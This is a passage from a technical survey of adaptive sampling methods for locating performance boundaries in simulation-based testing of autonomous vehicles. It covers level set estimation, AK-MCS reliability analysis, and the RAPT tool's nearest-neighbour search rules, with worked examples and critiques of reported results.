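The straddle rule came without a stopping rule or any proof that it works. Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013) supplied both in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*. Their algorithm starts with a finite list of undecided scenarios and keeps an interval of plausible scores for each. After every run, it recomputes the intervals and classifies scenarios using a tolerance $\epsilon$. A scenario moves to the "above" set if the lower end of its interval plus $\epsilon$ exceeds the threshold, and to the "below" set if the upper end minus $\epsilon$ does not. The rest stay undecided, and the next run goes to the one with the largest *ambiguity*, calculated as in the straddle rule but with an adjustable multiplier in place of 1.96. The algorithm stops when no scenario is undecided.

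A larger tolerance $\epsilon$ requires fewer runs but makes the classification less accurate. With a multiplier of 1.96, the candidate with mean 0.1 and $\sigma$ 0.1 has an interval from −0.096 to 0.296. It remains undecided at $\epsilon = 0.02$, but at $\epsilon = 0.1$ the algorithm classifies it as above the threshold, even though the model gives it a 16% chance of being below. If the score is fuel reserve, the tester should therefore set $\epsilon$ to the largest shortfall they could tolerate.

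The guarantee has two parts. The algorithm stops after a number of runs that a formula bounds. When it stops, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every scenario on the list is on the correct side of a threshold that differs from the true one by at most $\epsilon$. To get this, the multiplier must be $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ with

$$\beta_t = 2\log\!\left(\frac{|D|\,\pi^2 t^2}{6\delta}\right),$$

where $|D|$ is the length of the list and $t$ here counts the runs so far. For 10,000 scenarios and $\delta = 0.05$, the multiplier is 5.0 at the first run and 6.6 at the hundredth. Gotovos and colleagues thought this too cautious and used 3 in their experiments, so the experiments did not meet the conditions of the guarantee.

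The tests used internet delays to 1,568 servers, with a threshold of 200 milliseconds, and algae measurements from Lake Zurich. The new algorithm and the straddle rule performed about equally well, and both clearly beat sampling where the variance was largest. The lake test was favourable because its 10,000 test points came from a Gaussian process fitted to the real measurements, and so matched the model's assumptions.

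They also tried batches of 30, which matters for a tool like RAPT that sends its runs to a cluster. Taking the 30 highest straddle values wastes runs, since the top candidates are often neighbours. It works much better to pick one, recompute the variances as if it had already run, and pick the next. The program can do this before any result comes back because the variance does not depend on the scores. Batches chosen this way needed only slightly more runs than points chosen one at a time.

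### Rules from computer experiments and structural engineering

Statisticians and structural engineers developed their own rules for the same problem. Ranjan, Bingham and Michailidis proposed one in 2008 that scores each possible outcome by how close it would land to the threshold $a$. Bingham and colleagues give it as

$$I(X) = \epsilon^2 - \min\{(y(X)-a)^2,\ \epsilon^2\}, \qquad \epsilon = 1.96\,\sigma(X),$$

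where $\epsilon$ is now a distance that grows with the model's uncertainty. An outcome exactly on the threshold earns $\epsilon^2$, and one farther away than $\epsilon$ earns nothing. Since nobody knows $y(X)$ in advance, the rule runs the scenario with the highest expected value of $I$. In their example, a volcano simulator with two parameters, flow volume and friction angle, the boundary separates flows above and below one metre at a critical place. After 32 opening runs, the rule chose a point near the predicted boundary where the uncertainty was large. The rule also extends to several thresholds on one score, which would suit a mission with more than two performance modes.

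The same idea appears in structural reliability as the *expected feasibility function*. It uses a tolerance of $2\sigma$ and a reward that declines linearly with distance from the threshold. The search stops when the highest expected reward falls below 0.001.

Echard, Gayton and Lemaire (2011), in *AK-MCS*, took a different approach. Their goal was a structure's failure probability, for which only the sign of the score matters, with failure at zero or below. Huang and colleagues describe the procedure. The program draws a large population of scenarios from the probability distribution of real conditions, runs a few of them, and fits a Gaussian process. It then calculates

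$$U(X) = \frac{|\mu(X)|}{\sigma(X)}$$

for every member of the population, runs the one with the smallest $U$, and repeats until every $U$ is at least 2. The estimated failure probability is the share of the population with a predicted score of zero or less.

The rules rank the three earlier candidates differently:

| Candidate | Straddle | Ranjan and colleagues' rule | Expected feasibility | $U$ |
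|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.1, $\sigma$ 0.1 | 0.096 | 0.023 | 0.092 | **1.0** |
| Mean 0.8, $\sigma$ 0.5 | **0.18** | **0.378** | **0.292** | 1.6 |
| Mean 0.05, $\sigma$ 0.02 | −0.011 | 0.0002 | 0.004 | 2.5 |

The bold entry in each column is the candidate that runs first. AK-MCS chooses the candidate with mean 0.1 because it has a 16% chance of being on the wrong side of the threshold, against 5.5% for the one with mean 0.8. The other three rules also account for the size of the uncertainty, so they sample the poorly explored region first. A straddle value is negative exactly when $U$ exceeds 1.96, so straddle and AK-MCS nearly agree on which scenarios are settled but run the others in a different order.

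Huang and colleagues compared methods on a cubic function of two random variables with a failure probability of 0.57%. Over 20 repeats, AK-MCS needed about 21 runs and had an average error of 0.90%, while expected feasibility needed about 17 runs and had an error of 1.39%. A million runs of the true function, sampled with a Latin hypercube, had an error of 0.84%, so almost all of AK-MCS's error came from its random population rather than its surrogate. A smooth function of two variables is an easy case, though. *Active learning for structural reliability* (2021) makes a wider comparison, testing 39 combinations of such methods on 20 problems.

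The size of the population also limits AK-MCS. Huang and colleagues' procedure accepts the estimate when its relative sampling error is below 5%, which takes a population of roughly 400 divided by the failure probability. That is 70,000 scenarios in the cubic example but 400 million for a one-in-a-million failure. *Extension of AK-MCS for the efficient computation of very small failure probabilities* replaces the simple random population to reach probabilities of about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ and to handle several failure regions. AK-MCS also draws its candidates from real conditions, so few of them land where conditions are rare, and the method locates the boundary poorly there. This has little effect on the estimated failure rate but leaves a boundary map incomplete in those regions.

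According to *CSP-free adaptive Kriging surrogate model method for reliability analysis* (2023), stopping at $U = 2$ means a 2.3% chance that the model has misclassified a scenario. This is the model's estimate, and it covers only the boundaries the model has learned. *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis* (2026) reports failure probabilities that were too low when the model had not learned some of the failure modes.

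### What the guarantees assume

The theorem of Gotovos and colleagues holds if the score is a random draw from a Gaussian process whose kernel the tester knows, and if any noise is normal and independent with known variance. The probability $1-\delta$ is over draws from that process. A real system's score is not generated this way, so the tester has to judge whether the kernel describes how quickly the score varies. Most kernels also assume that the score varies equally quickly throughout the scenario space. This is unlikely to be true for a vehicle that crosses open water in one half of the space and steers between obstacles in the other.

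In practice the program estimates the kernel from the runs, and an unlucky first batch can make the model's uncertainty far too small. Bingham and colleagues show this with a simulator of a tidal turbine's power that has two position parameters. After 20 runs, the model predicted 123.5 megawatts at a new position, with a standard deviation of 5.67. The simulator returned 159.7, which is 6.4 standard deviations higher. The first runs were in areas where power changes slowly, and the new one was at a peak. Refitting the model with this run raised the uncertainty elsewhere. At one edge of the space, it rose from barely 15 megawatts to more than 20 in places.

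A search that refits can at least partly recover from such a mistake. The sorting algorithm recovers less well because it intersects each new interval with all the earlier ones, so an interval can never widen, and it never moves a scenario it has already sorted. A tester who doubts the kernel could recompute the sorting from scratch after every refit, but the proof would then no longer apply.

The bound on the number of runs is also of little use with many parameters. For a common smooth kernel, it requires $T$ runs such that

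$$\frac{T}{(\log T)^{d+2}} \ge \frac{C}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $C$ a constant. At 150,000 runs, RAPT's field-test budget, the left side is about 7 for two parameters and about 10⁻¹¹ for thirteen. The search may do far better than its bound, but the theorem gives no practical assurance at that size.

Later work relaxes some of these conditions. Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) prove that their rule, which tries to enlarge the region known to lie above the threshold, keeps exploring even when the assumed process is wrong. Their guarantee is asymptotic, so it doesn't cover a fixed budget of runs. Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee*, remove the need for a finite list of scenarios. *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (2025) presents a stopping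 criterion tied to a stated accuracy and confidence. Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions*, use one rule to search globally for regions near the threshold and another to refine them locally. They report better accuracy than existing methods for the same number of runs on synthetic and real problems.

Ait Abdelmalek-Lomenech, Bect and Vazquez (2025), in *Bayesian Active Learning of (small) Quantile Sets through Expected Estimator Modification*, separate parameters that someone chooses from parameters that vary by chance, and look for choices that keep the probability of a bad outcome below a limit. This version of the problem suits mission planning. For an underwater vehicle, it could mean finding the routes that fail in fewer than 5% of likely currents. Their method requires the score to be a continuous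 function of the parameters, and a score from decision software often isn't.

### Why a sudden jump breaks the method

Suppose a vehicle scores +1 when it completes the mission and −1 when it doesn't, and the search has one success and one failure. The earlier kernel gives the two runs a correlation of 0.41. With the variance estimated from their scores, the model predicts a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.39 halfway between them, so its 95% interval runs from −0.77 to 0.77. The true score there is either +1 or −1, so it must lie outside the interval.

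The straddle rule still makes a sensible choice, since the midpoint has the highest value and running it halves the gap. The sorting does worse. A quarter of the way from the success to the failure, the mean is 0.58 and the standard deviation 0.29, so the whole interval is just above zero and the algorithm would sort that scenario as a success. But the two runs contain no information about where between them the jump lies. If it lies in the first quarter, the algorithm has sorted some failures as successes and will not return to them. Raising the multiplier from 1.96 to 3 shrinks the stretch where this can happen from a quarter of the gap to just under a fifth.

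Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, point out that if a score jumps from one side of the threshold to the other, no scenario has exactly the threshold score. A regression model then has no contour to find, even though the boundary is well defined. Kernels that assume smoothness also blur the jump and put the boundary in the wrong place.

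They compared the straddle rule with classifiers, which learn only which side of the threshold each run fell on. They measured accuracy by the $F_1$ score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect map. The Gaussian process used a kernel suited to rough functions, and both approaches chose runs in batches.

| Simulator | Parameters | Runs, from first batch to end | Repeats | Result of the straddle rule |
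|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball rolling between two hollows | 3 | 20 to 250 | 200 | never reached 0.97 |
| Genetic switch with two stable states | 4 | 30 to 250 | 200 | never reached 0.95 |
| Flood wave after a dam break | 4 | 30 to 200 | 50 | did not reach acceptable accuracy |

On the genetic switch, Betti and colleagues' own classifier-based search reached 0.99 in some repeats. The rolling ball is the most similar to a mission with a yes-or-no outcome, because the ball always ends up in one of the hollows and the threshold is the ridge between them. On that simulator, the straddle rule did well with few runs and fell behind only when the comparison required high accuracy. Betti and colleagues chose simulators with jumps or very steep changes, so the results provide little evidence about scores that change gradually.

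The results were similar on the function with jumps that Bryan and colleagues tested. The straddle rule needed 963 runs, about nine times as many as on the smooth function, but random selection needed 7,727. A Gaussian process can therefore be a reasonable way to find roughly where a jump is, even if its intervals there are wrong.

A tester can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a different score. In a cosmology study, Bryan and colleagues looked for the parameter settings that were consistent with the data at 95% confidence. They modelled the size of the misfit instead of the confidence level, because the confidence level was zero for most settings, whether the fit was poor or very poor. Similarly, a tester can record a vehicle's closest distance to a waypoint instead of whether it got there.

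This stops working where the software switches to a different decision. One of RAPT's two nearly identical runs ended in a collision and the other in an early return, so the distance travelled, the remaining fuel and the closest approach to an obstacle would all jump between them, and a finer score would not smooth out the jump. RAPT's own search does not need a threshold because it chooses runs where the predicted scores change steeply.

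## The boundary search used in RAPT

RAPT searches for places where neighbouring scenarios produce different outcomes, whatever those outcomes are. Mullins and colleagues developed two versions of the search. The 2017 version models the scores with a Gaussian process. The later version compares each candidate scenario with its nearest completed runs, and in 2019 they called it the best performer.

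### One round of the search

Both versions use the same loop, which Mullins describes in his thesis. The tester chooses the total number of runs $N$, the batch size $L$ and the number of proposals $p$, which must be larger than $L$.

1. The program draws $L$ scenarios at random, and the simulator runs them.
2. The program adds the results to the data and fits its model to every run so far, with all parameters and scores rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
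3. It draws $p$ new scenarios at random, without running them.
4. An acquisition rule gives each proposal a value, and the $L$ proposals with the highest values become the next batch.
5. The cycle repeats until the budget is gone.

In the simulation study with eighteen parameters, $N$ was a million and $L$ was 10,000, which makes 100 rounds.

The ratio of proposals $p$ to batch size $L$ affects the search as much as the rule does. Suppose the strip around the boundaries takes up 5% of the scenario space and a batch has 10,000 runs. With 20,000 proposals, about 1,000 fall in the strip, so at least 9,000 runs must go elsewhere under any rule. With 200,000 proposals, about 10,000 fall in the strip and may fill the whole batch. Raising $p$ therefore gives a sharper map but less exploration.

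The loop also ranks all proposals against the same model, so two proposals that are very close together can both get a high value and both run. Picking proposals one at a time, as Gotovos and colleagues did for their batches, would fix this, since the program can update distances to the nearest runs after each pick as easily as it can update uncertainties.

### Slope times uncertainty

The first acquisition rule uses the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ that a Gaussian process predicts for a proposal $X$:

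$$M_{\text{GP}}(X) = |\nabla \mu(X)|^{\,g}\;\sigma(X)^{\,v}.$$

The gradient $\nabla\mu$ measures how steeply the predicted score changes around $X$, so a large value suggests a boundary. As in the straddle rule, the uncertainty $\sigma$ keeps the search from returning repeatedly to the first boundary it finds. The exponents $g$ and $v$ set the balance between slope and uncertainty.

The model assumes that the score varies equally fast along every parameter. It also treats the score as a number, so numbering the performance modes causes the same problem as numbering survey orders. The model treats the step from mode 1 to mode 5 as four times as steep as the step from mode 1 to mode 2.

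### Disagreement among neighbours

The second rule, which Mullins calls Nearest Neighbor Density and Variance (NNDV), does without a fitted surface. For each proposal, the program finds the $k$ nearest completed runs and calculates two quantities, the spread $\sigma_K$ of their scores and their mean distance $d_K$ from the proposal:

$$M_{\text{NNDV}}(X) = \sigma_K(X)^{\,g}\; d_K(X)^{\,v}.$$

For numerical scores, the spread is the variance among the neighbours. For modes, Mullins replaces it with a measure called unalikeability, the share of pairs of neighbours that disagree:

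$$u = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} c(x_i, x_j)}{k^2 - k},$$

where $c$ is 1 if neighbours $i$ and $j$ had different outcomes and 0 if they had the same one. The sum counts every pair twice, and so does the denominator.

Take a proposal whose five nearest runs include three successes and two failures. Five runs form ten pairs, and 3 × 2 = 6 of them consist of a success and a failure, so the disagreement is 0.6. If the mean distance is 0.1 and both exponents are 1, the value is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Here it is beside three other proposals:

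| Five nearest runs | Disagreement | Mean distance | Value, $g=1$, $v=1$ | Value, $g=2$, $v=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 successes, 2 failures | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.060 | **0.036** |
| 4 successes, 1 failure | 0.4 | 0.20 | **0.080** | 0.032 |
| 3 successes, 2 failures | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| 5 successes | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

With equal exponents, the program ranks the second proposal highest because it lies in a thinly sampled area, even though there is less disagreement around it. Raising $g$ to 2 puts the first proposal ahead. The third ranks low under both settings because its part of the boundary already has many runs.

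With two possible outcomes and five neighbours, the disagreement can only be 0, 0.4 or 0.6, so distance mostly determines the ranking of proposals near a boundary. In effect, the rule finds the strip where neighbours disagree and then fills the largest gaps in it. As runs accumulate, the five nearest neighbours lie closer together, and the strip narrows around the boundary.

The rule treats any two different modes as equally different, so the numbering of the modes doesn't matter. It also doesn't assume that scores change smoothly, an assumption that causes problems for a Gaussian process where scores jump.

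### Computing cost

Mullins prefers neighbours to a Gaussian process partly because they take less computation. Fitting a Gaussian process to $n$ runs takes work proportional to $n^3$, so doubling the number of runs multiplies the work by eight. Finding $k$ neighbours for every run takes work proportional to $k\,n\log n$, which slightly more than doubles. RAPT refits the model from scratch in every round, so the total work for a search grows as $n^4/L$ with a Gaussian process and as $k\,(n^2/L)\log n$ with neighbours.

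The Gaussian process is impractical for a million runs. Its table of kernel values would have $10^{12}$ entries, about 8 terabytes at double precision, and solving it would take on the order of $10^{18}$ operations. A neighbour search only has to store the list of runs, which for eighteen parameters is 18 million numbers, and takes around $10^8$ operations with five neighbours. In 2017, the team had hoped to speed up the Gaussian process by fitting many small local ones, whereas NNDV is local by design.

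NNDV's shorter computing time matters little in a small study. In Mullins's tests with 1,000 runs, the Gaussian-process search took about 3 seconds of computing and NNDV took 0.6 seconds. If each run is a two-hour mission, the simulations take 2,000 machine-hours, so the difference is negligible. Computing time decides the choice only when runs are quick enough to make in the hundreds of thousands. With a few hundred long runs, the choice has to depend on which method finds the boundary in fewer runs.

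### Trials on functions with known boundaries

Nobody knows where the true boundaries of a real vehicle's software lie, so Mullins and colleagues compared the rules on three artificial functions:

- Custom2D has two parameters and one numerical score. They built eleven features into its surface, including peaks, valleys, plateaus and cliffs, and defined its boundaries as the places where the slope is locally steepest. It resembles a map of remaining fuel.
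- Plates2D has two parameters and five possible outcomes. They scattered labelled seed points over a square, and each scenario gets the label of the nearest seed, so the map is a patchwork of cells with straight edges. It resembles a map of performance modes.
- Plates3D does the same in a cube.

They compared both rules with a Sobol sequence, the space-filling design from the opening section, and with LOLA-Voronoi, an existing adaptive method that alternates between sampling where the score changes steeply and where there are few runs. LOLA-Voronoi was designed to make a model accurate everywhere rather than to find boundaries.

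The results include three measures. *Convergence* is the number of runs a method needed before 90% of the known boundary had a run nearby. *Precision* is the share of runs that landed near a boundary. *Coverage* is the share of the boundary that had a run nearby after a fixed number of runs.

| Method | Custom2D, runs to 90% | Plates2D, runs to 90% | Plates3D, runs to 90% | Plates3D precision, 3,000 runs | Plates3D coverage, 3,000 runs | Plates3D computing time |
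|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol | 800 | 1,100 | 26,200 | 3.5% | 1.3% | 0.2 s |
| LOLA-Voronoi | 800 | 960 | no figure | 4.2% | 1.5% | 246 s |
| Gaussian process | 700 | 600 | 21,300 | 7.4% | 2.6% | 33 s |
| NNDV | 700 | 500 | 12,100 | 12.2% | 4.7% | 2 s |

On the two patchwork functions, NNDV needed fewer than half as many runs as Sobol. The Gaussian-process search came close to that on Plates2D but needed only 19% fewer runs than Sobol on Plates3D. On Custom2D, where many slopes are gradual, both methods needed an eighth fewer runs. Adaptive sampling seems to help most when outcomes switch abruptly, as mission outcomes often do.

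NNDV's advantage over Sobol is a constant factor, though. Both methods needed 24 times as many runs on Plates3D as on Plates2D. Two functions are too few to establish a rule, but there is no sign here that the search avoids the growth in runs with each added parameter.

The table gives one figure per method, with no spread over repeated searches. Results can vary with the random starting batch, so the gap between 600 and 500 runs on Plates2D could be luck. The gap between 21,300 and 12,100 is harder to explain that way, particularly as the same method also does better on precision and coverage on Plates3D.

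One oddity that affects how far the thesis's figures can be relied on is the meaning of "near" a boundary. In 2017, Mullins and colleagues counted a run towards precision if it lay within 5% of a boundary, and counted a stretch of boundary as covered if it had a run within 1%. In 2019, they used 0.01 units for precision, which is 1% of a parameter's range. The thesis's figures fit 1% for both precision and coverage. A thousand evenly spread runs, each covering a circle of radius 0.01, cover about 31% of a unit square, and the thesis reports 31.7% coverage for Sobol on Plates2D. In the cube, 3,000 spheres of that radius fill about 1.3%, which also matches the reported coverage.

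But at that tolerance, Sobol would need at least 2,900 runs to reach 90% coverage of Plates2D instead of the listed 1,100, and at least 215,000 on Plates3D instead of 26,200. The run counts must therefore be based on a looser tolerance, roughly 2% of the range by the same arithmetic. The comparison between methods is still valid if all four were held to the same tolerance. A tester who wants to locate boundaries to within 1% would probably need far more runs than the table lists.

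The second oddity is that the thesis gives Sobol, the Gaussian process and NNDV the same precision, coverage and computing time on Custom2D as on Plates2D, apart from rounding. Their precision, for example, is 6.4%, 11.6% and 19.2% on both functions, and the Gaussian process takes 2.96 seconds of computing on both. Only LOLA-Voronoi's figures and the run counts differ. Sobol's coverage should be about equal on any two-parameter function, but the two adaptive searches would be very unlikely to match on such different surfaces down to hundredths of a second. Someone probably copied the figures for one function into the rows for the other. The two-parameter percentages are worth checking against the journal article on which the thesis chapter is based, *Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation of autonomous vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2018).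 The table uses the Plates3D figures because they don't have this problem.

The text of the thesis states that the Gaussian process search reached nearly full coverage of Plates2D in under half of Sobol's runs, but its table lists 600 runs against Sobol's 1,100, which is more than half. Only NNDV reached that coverage in under half of Sobol's runs.

### A failure pocket the search can pass over

The last row of the worked example had five successful neighbours, so its disagreement was zero and its value was zero. The value would still be zero at a distance of 0.9, for any positive $g$ and $v$, because the distance is multiplied by the disagreement. The rule therefore assigns zero value to further runs in an area where every run so far has succeeded, even if there have been only a handful.

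Suppose a vehicle with two parameters has one large boundary and a small circular pocket of failures deep inside the safe area. The pocket has a radius of 0.05 and covers 0.79% of the scenario space. If the first batch has 50 random runs, the chance that all of them miss the pocket is $0.9921^{50}$, or about 67%. If they all miss, every proposal in or around the pocket has five successful neighbours and a value of zero. Proposals near the large boundary all have positive values, so they fill the next two batches.

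A Sobol design of 500 runs would almost certainly find this pocket, because about four of the runs would land inside it. NNDV also used 500 runs to map Plates2D, but with that many runs it could map the large boundary very well and still miss the pocket in up to two searches out of three.

This changes only when a run fails inside the pocket. After one such failure, any proposal with that run among its five nearest gets a disagreement of 0.4, and its distance is also large because the area is thinly sampled. These proposals rank at the top, so the search maps the pocket quickly.

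The search explores in two situations. The first is when every run so far has had the same outcome. All proposals then have a value of zero, so the next batch is effectively random. This lasts only until the first failure, so a search that finds its large boundary early stops looking elsewhere sooner. The second is near the end, when the strip of disagreement has narrowed and fewer random proposals land in it. If fewer than $L$ do, the program fills the rest of the batch with proposals of zero value. Mullins observed that on the two-parameter functions precision began to fall once coverage reached 100%, and took this to mean that the search had saturated the boundaries and moved on to the rest of the space. Filling batches with zero-value proposals would produce the same pattern. A tester with a fixed budget may not reach this stage.

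The Gaussian-process rule favours exploring wide gaps between successes over wide gaps between failures. If success scores 1 and failure 0, and the model assumes an average of 0 before any runs, as Mullins specifies, the predicted mean falls towards 0 in a wide gap between successes. The rule multiplies the resulting slope by the large uncertainty there, so the gap gets a positive value. In a gap between failures, the mean stays at 0 and there is no slope. This preference happens to be useful, because a hidden failure among successes would matter more than a hidden success among failures, but swapping the two labels would reverse it.

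The trials above reveal little about this weakness because the walls between the cells of a patchwork generally join up, so a search that has found one wall can follow it to the next. An isolated pocket has no wall leading to it. The weakness should also matter less for a vehicle that fails often. If failures made up half of all scenarios and were thoroughly mixed with successes, five neighbours would all have the same outcome only about 6% of the time, compared with 95% if failures made up 1%. The rule therefore explores least on systems that almost always work, which are the ones closest to approval.

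### Ways to keep exploring

The simplest fix is to reserve part of every batch for random runs. If a fifth of the 500 runs in the pocket example were random, those 100 runs plus the opening 50 would cut the chance of missing the pocket from 67% to about 31%. This would leave up to 100 fewer runs for the known boundary. Relying only on a larger opening batch would use more runs, because a 95% chance of hitting the pocket takes 380 random runs.

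*Adaptive surrogate models for parametric studies* (2019) describes MIVor, a method that looks for parameter settings that make a system move chaotically. Until it finds a chaotic run, it places runs only by their spacing. After that, it uses a random number at each step to choose whether to explore or to sample near an edge between chaotic and regular motion, so exploration never stops completely.

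Wisnowski, Karl and Ahner built Boundary Explorer, an add-in for the statistics package JMP. They credit the 2018 journal article for the idea but wanted a tool that smaller test teams could use. Like NNDV, it looks at five nearest neighbours and, for numerical scores, multiplies the spread of the scores by the neighbours' mean distance. But it rates completed runs instead of random proposals, then builds new scenarios from them. One kind lies halfway between the two members of a boundary pair, so each round can halve the gap. Another shifts a boundary run by a random amount in every parameter, which can reach slightly into unexplored regions.

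The add-in also has a gap-filling option that ignores the scores. It spreads a dense set of candidate scenarios over the existing runs and picks those with the fewest completed runs among their ten nearest neighbours. It picks them in ten passes because a single pass would put too many runs in the largest gap. Using this option alongside the boundary search would send some runs into an area where every run so far has succeeded, which NNDV's formula alone will not do.

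Mullins himself changed the formula in a later chapter of the thesis, where he adapted the search for a ground robot that has to right itself after tipping over. The boundaries there separate positions in which the robot is stable from positions in which it topples. The new rule adds the two terms instead of multiplying them:

$$I(X) = \alpha\,\sigma(X) + \beta\,V(X),$$

where $\sigma$ is now the variance of the neighbours' outcomes, $V$ is the distance to the farthest of them, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. Take both weights as 1 and count a stable position as 1 and an unstable one as 0. Three stable neighbours and two unstable ones have a variance of 0.24, so with the farthest at 0.1, the value is 0.34. A proposal whose neighbours all agree, with the farthest at 0.4, gets 0.40 and runs first.

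He also added two cut-off distances. The search discards a proposal whose neighbours agree once the farthest neighbour is closer than the larger distance, and a proposal whose neighbours disagree only once the farthest is closer than the smaller one. It ends when no proposals remain. On three simple robots with one to three joints, the search found the same set of transitions between stable positions as an earlier grid search, with about a tenth as many queries to the simulator. For the robot with two joints, simulation time fell from 550 seconds to 75.

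With the cut-offs, unlike the original rule, the tester can expect the finished search to have placed several runs in any pocket with room for a ball whose radius is the larger cut-off, provided that the random proposals were dense enough to fall near the pocket's centre. With two parameters and a cut-off of 0.1, it takes at least 32 runs to put one within that distance of every point. With eighteen parameters, even a cut-off of 0.5, half of each parameter's range, would take at least 3.2 million runs, more than three times the number in RAPT's simulation study.

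## Searching many parameters with slow simulations

Runs spread evenly over a scenario space are far apart when there are many parameters. In RAPT's eighteen-parameter simulation study, 850,000 such runs would lie at least 0.52 from their nearest neighbours on average, with each parameter rescaled to between 0 and 1. If all eighteen parameters contribute equally to that gap, neighbouring runs differ by about an eighth of each parameter's range. Halving the gap would take 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) times as many runs. Testers can avoid this problem only by concentrating on the parameters that matter most or by making each run much faster, and Mullins tried both.

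### How irrelevant parameters distort distance

RAPT's NNDV rule looks for proposals whose nearest completed runs disagree, so it works only if nearby runs are informative. A parameter with no effect on the outcome still adds to the distance between two scenarios. For two random scenarios, each parameter adds 1/6 to the squared distance on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Three relevant parameters therefore add 0.5 ± 0.34, while ten irrelevant ones add 1.67 ± 0.62, so the irrelevant parameters mostly determine which runs are nearest. The neighbours' outcomes are then close to a random draw from the whole space, and disagreement is about equally high everywhere, which gives the rule little basis for choosing between proposals.

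The harm comes from the variation in those added distances. If the ten irrelevant parameters added exactly 1.67 to every squared distance, all runs would look almost equally far away, but the nearest ones would still be the right ones. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) describes cases like this, in which the relative gap between the closest and farthest points shrinks to zero as noisy dimensions are added, yet a point's nearest neighbour is very likely still the true one. *Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect* (Peng, Gui and Wu, 2024) concludes instead that nearest-neighbour search becomes meaningless as dimensions increase, for any of three classical families of distance.

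*Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) quotes a definition under which a nearest neighbor search is unstable for a given $\varepsilon$ if most points lie within $1+\varepsilon$ times the distance to the nearest one. Extra simulation runs are a poor remedy because, according to *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012), the contrast between near and far points grows very slowly with the number of points when there are many dimensions. The same paper notes that distances bunch together more slowly when the dimensions depend on each other, but this doesn't help a tester who draws every parameter independently.

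### Weighting each parameter by its importance

RAPT addresses this with a variant called Scaled Neighborhood Density and Variance (S-NDV). In each round, the program fits a classification tree to the completed runs. The tree splits the runs repeatedly, each time using the condition that best separates the outcomes, such as whether the mission started before 04:00. A parameter's importance reflects how much its splits improve that separation. The program multiplies each parameter by its importance before it looks for neighbours, so unimportant parameters hardly affect distance.

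Suppose start time has a weight of 1 and the position of a small obstacle has a weight of 0.1. Run A differs from a proposal by 0.05 in start time and 0.5 in obstacle position, and run B differs only by 0.3 in start time. The weights reduce A's distance from the proposal from 0.50 to 0.07 and leave B's at 0.30, so A replaces B as the closer neighbour and its outcome counts for more.

A mission with $m$ scores gets one tree per score, because a parameter may affect fuel use without affecting collisions. The value of a proposal is the average

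$$M_{\text{scaled}}(X) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} M_{\text{NNDV}}(X \circ V_i),$$

where $V_i$ is the list of weights for score $i$ and $\circ$ multiplies each parameter by its weight. Fitting the trees takes extra time but does not change how the computing cost grows with the number of runs.

Mullins tested the weights on Plates3D, the patchwork function with three parameters, by adding up to ten parameters that had no effect. Each search had 10,000 runs. NNDV's precision fell by about 90%, until the search did about as well as a Sobol design. S-NDV's precision fell by about 15%. He also measured coverage but gives these percentages only for precision. He left out the Gaussian-process search because it needed too much computing.

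This is an easy test for a tree, since the added parameters were pure noise. Mullins also tried a harder test, joining four two-parameter functions into a system with eight parameters and four scores, where every parameter mattered to exactly one score. When the program searched all four scores at once, NNDV again lost most of its advantage. S-NDV lost some of it but still beat the Sobol design. Averaging over scores weakens the search because each score pulls it towards different boundaries.

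The weights can also be misleading. A tree chooses its splits one at a time, so it may be slow to detect two parameters that matter only in combination. If a vehicle fails whenever exactly one of two barriers is far north, neither barrier's position alone separates successes from failures. Both may start with low weights, and the search would then do little to explore the boundary that depends on them. Like the sensitivity analysis that removed RAPT's small obstacles, the weights also average over the whole scenario space.

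Adaptive search saves a lot of simulation time when some parameters have little effect on the outcome. Mullins used his other adaptive search, the one for robots that right themselves, on a bomb-disposal robot with five arm joints. He estimated that a grid search with a spacing of 5 degrees would have taken over a month with four joints. The adaptive search did not show the same explosive growth at four and five joints, which he attributes to the wrist and gripper having almost no effect on whether the robot can right itself.

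### A million runs of the underwater mission

Mullins compared the valid runs from two sets of a million runs of the eighteen-parameter mission, with 850,000 from the Sobol design and 883,000 from S-NDV. APL had deliberately given the vehicle poor decision-making software so that all four performance modes would occur often enough to study. There were no known boundaries against which to measure precision or coverage, so he looked at how the runs were distributed and how close they came to a boundary.

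S-NDV produced a more even mix of boundary types. The share of boundary samples from the most common boundary, between safety success and total failure, fell by 20%, while every other boundary's share grew by at least 50%. If both figures are relative changes, the most common boundary had at least 71% of the boundary samples in the Sobol set and at least 57% in the S-NDV set. Most of S-NDV's boundary samples therefore still came from one type of transition, but it found many more examples of the rare types.

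The mean distance to the boundary fell by about 10%. Part of that drop comes from the changed mix of samples, since the distance fell by only 4% to 8% within each type of boundary. In a space with eighteen parameters, even a reduction this small would otherwise take many more runs. A space-filling design would need about 6.7 times as many runs to bring neighbouring samples 10% closer together, and between 2 and 4.5 times as many to bring them 4% to 8% closer.

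The gain is small for an engineer comparing two scenarios. If neighbours in the Sobol set are 0.52 apart and the difference is spread equally across the parameters, they differ by about 90 minutes in start time and 100 metres in a barrier's east-west position. Reducing the distance by 10% leaves about 80 minutes and 90 metres, and most such pairs are still too far apart for the engineer to tell which difference changed the outcome.

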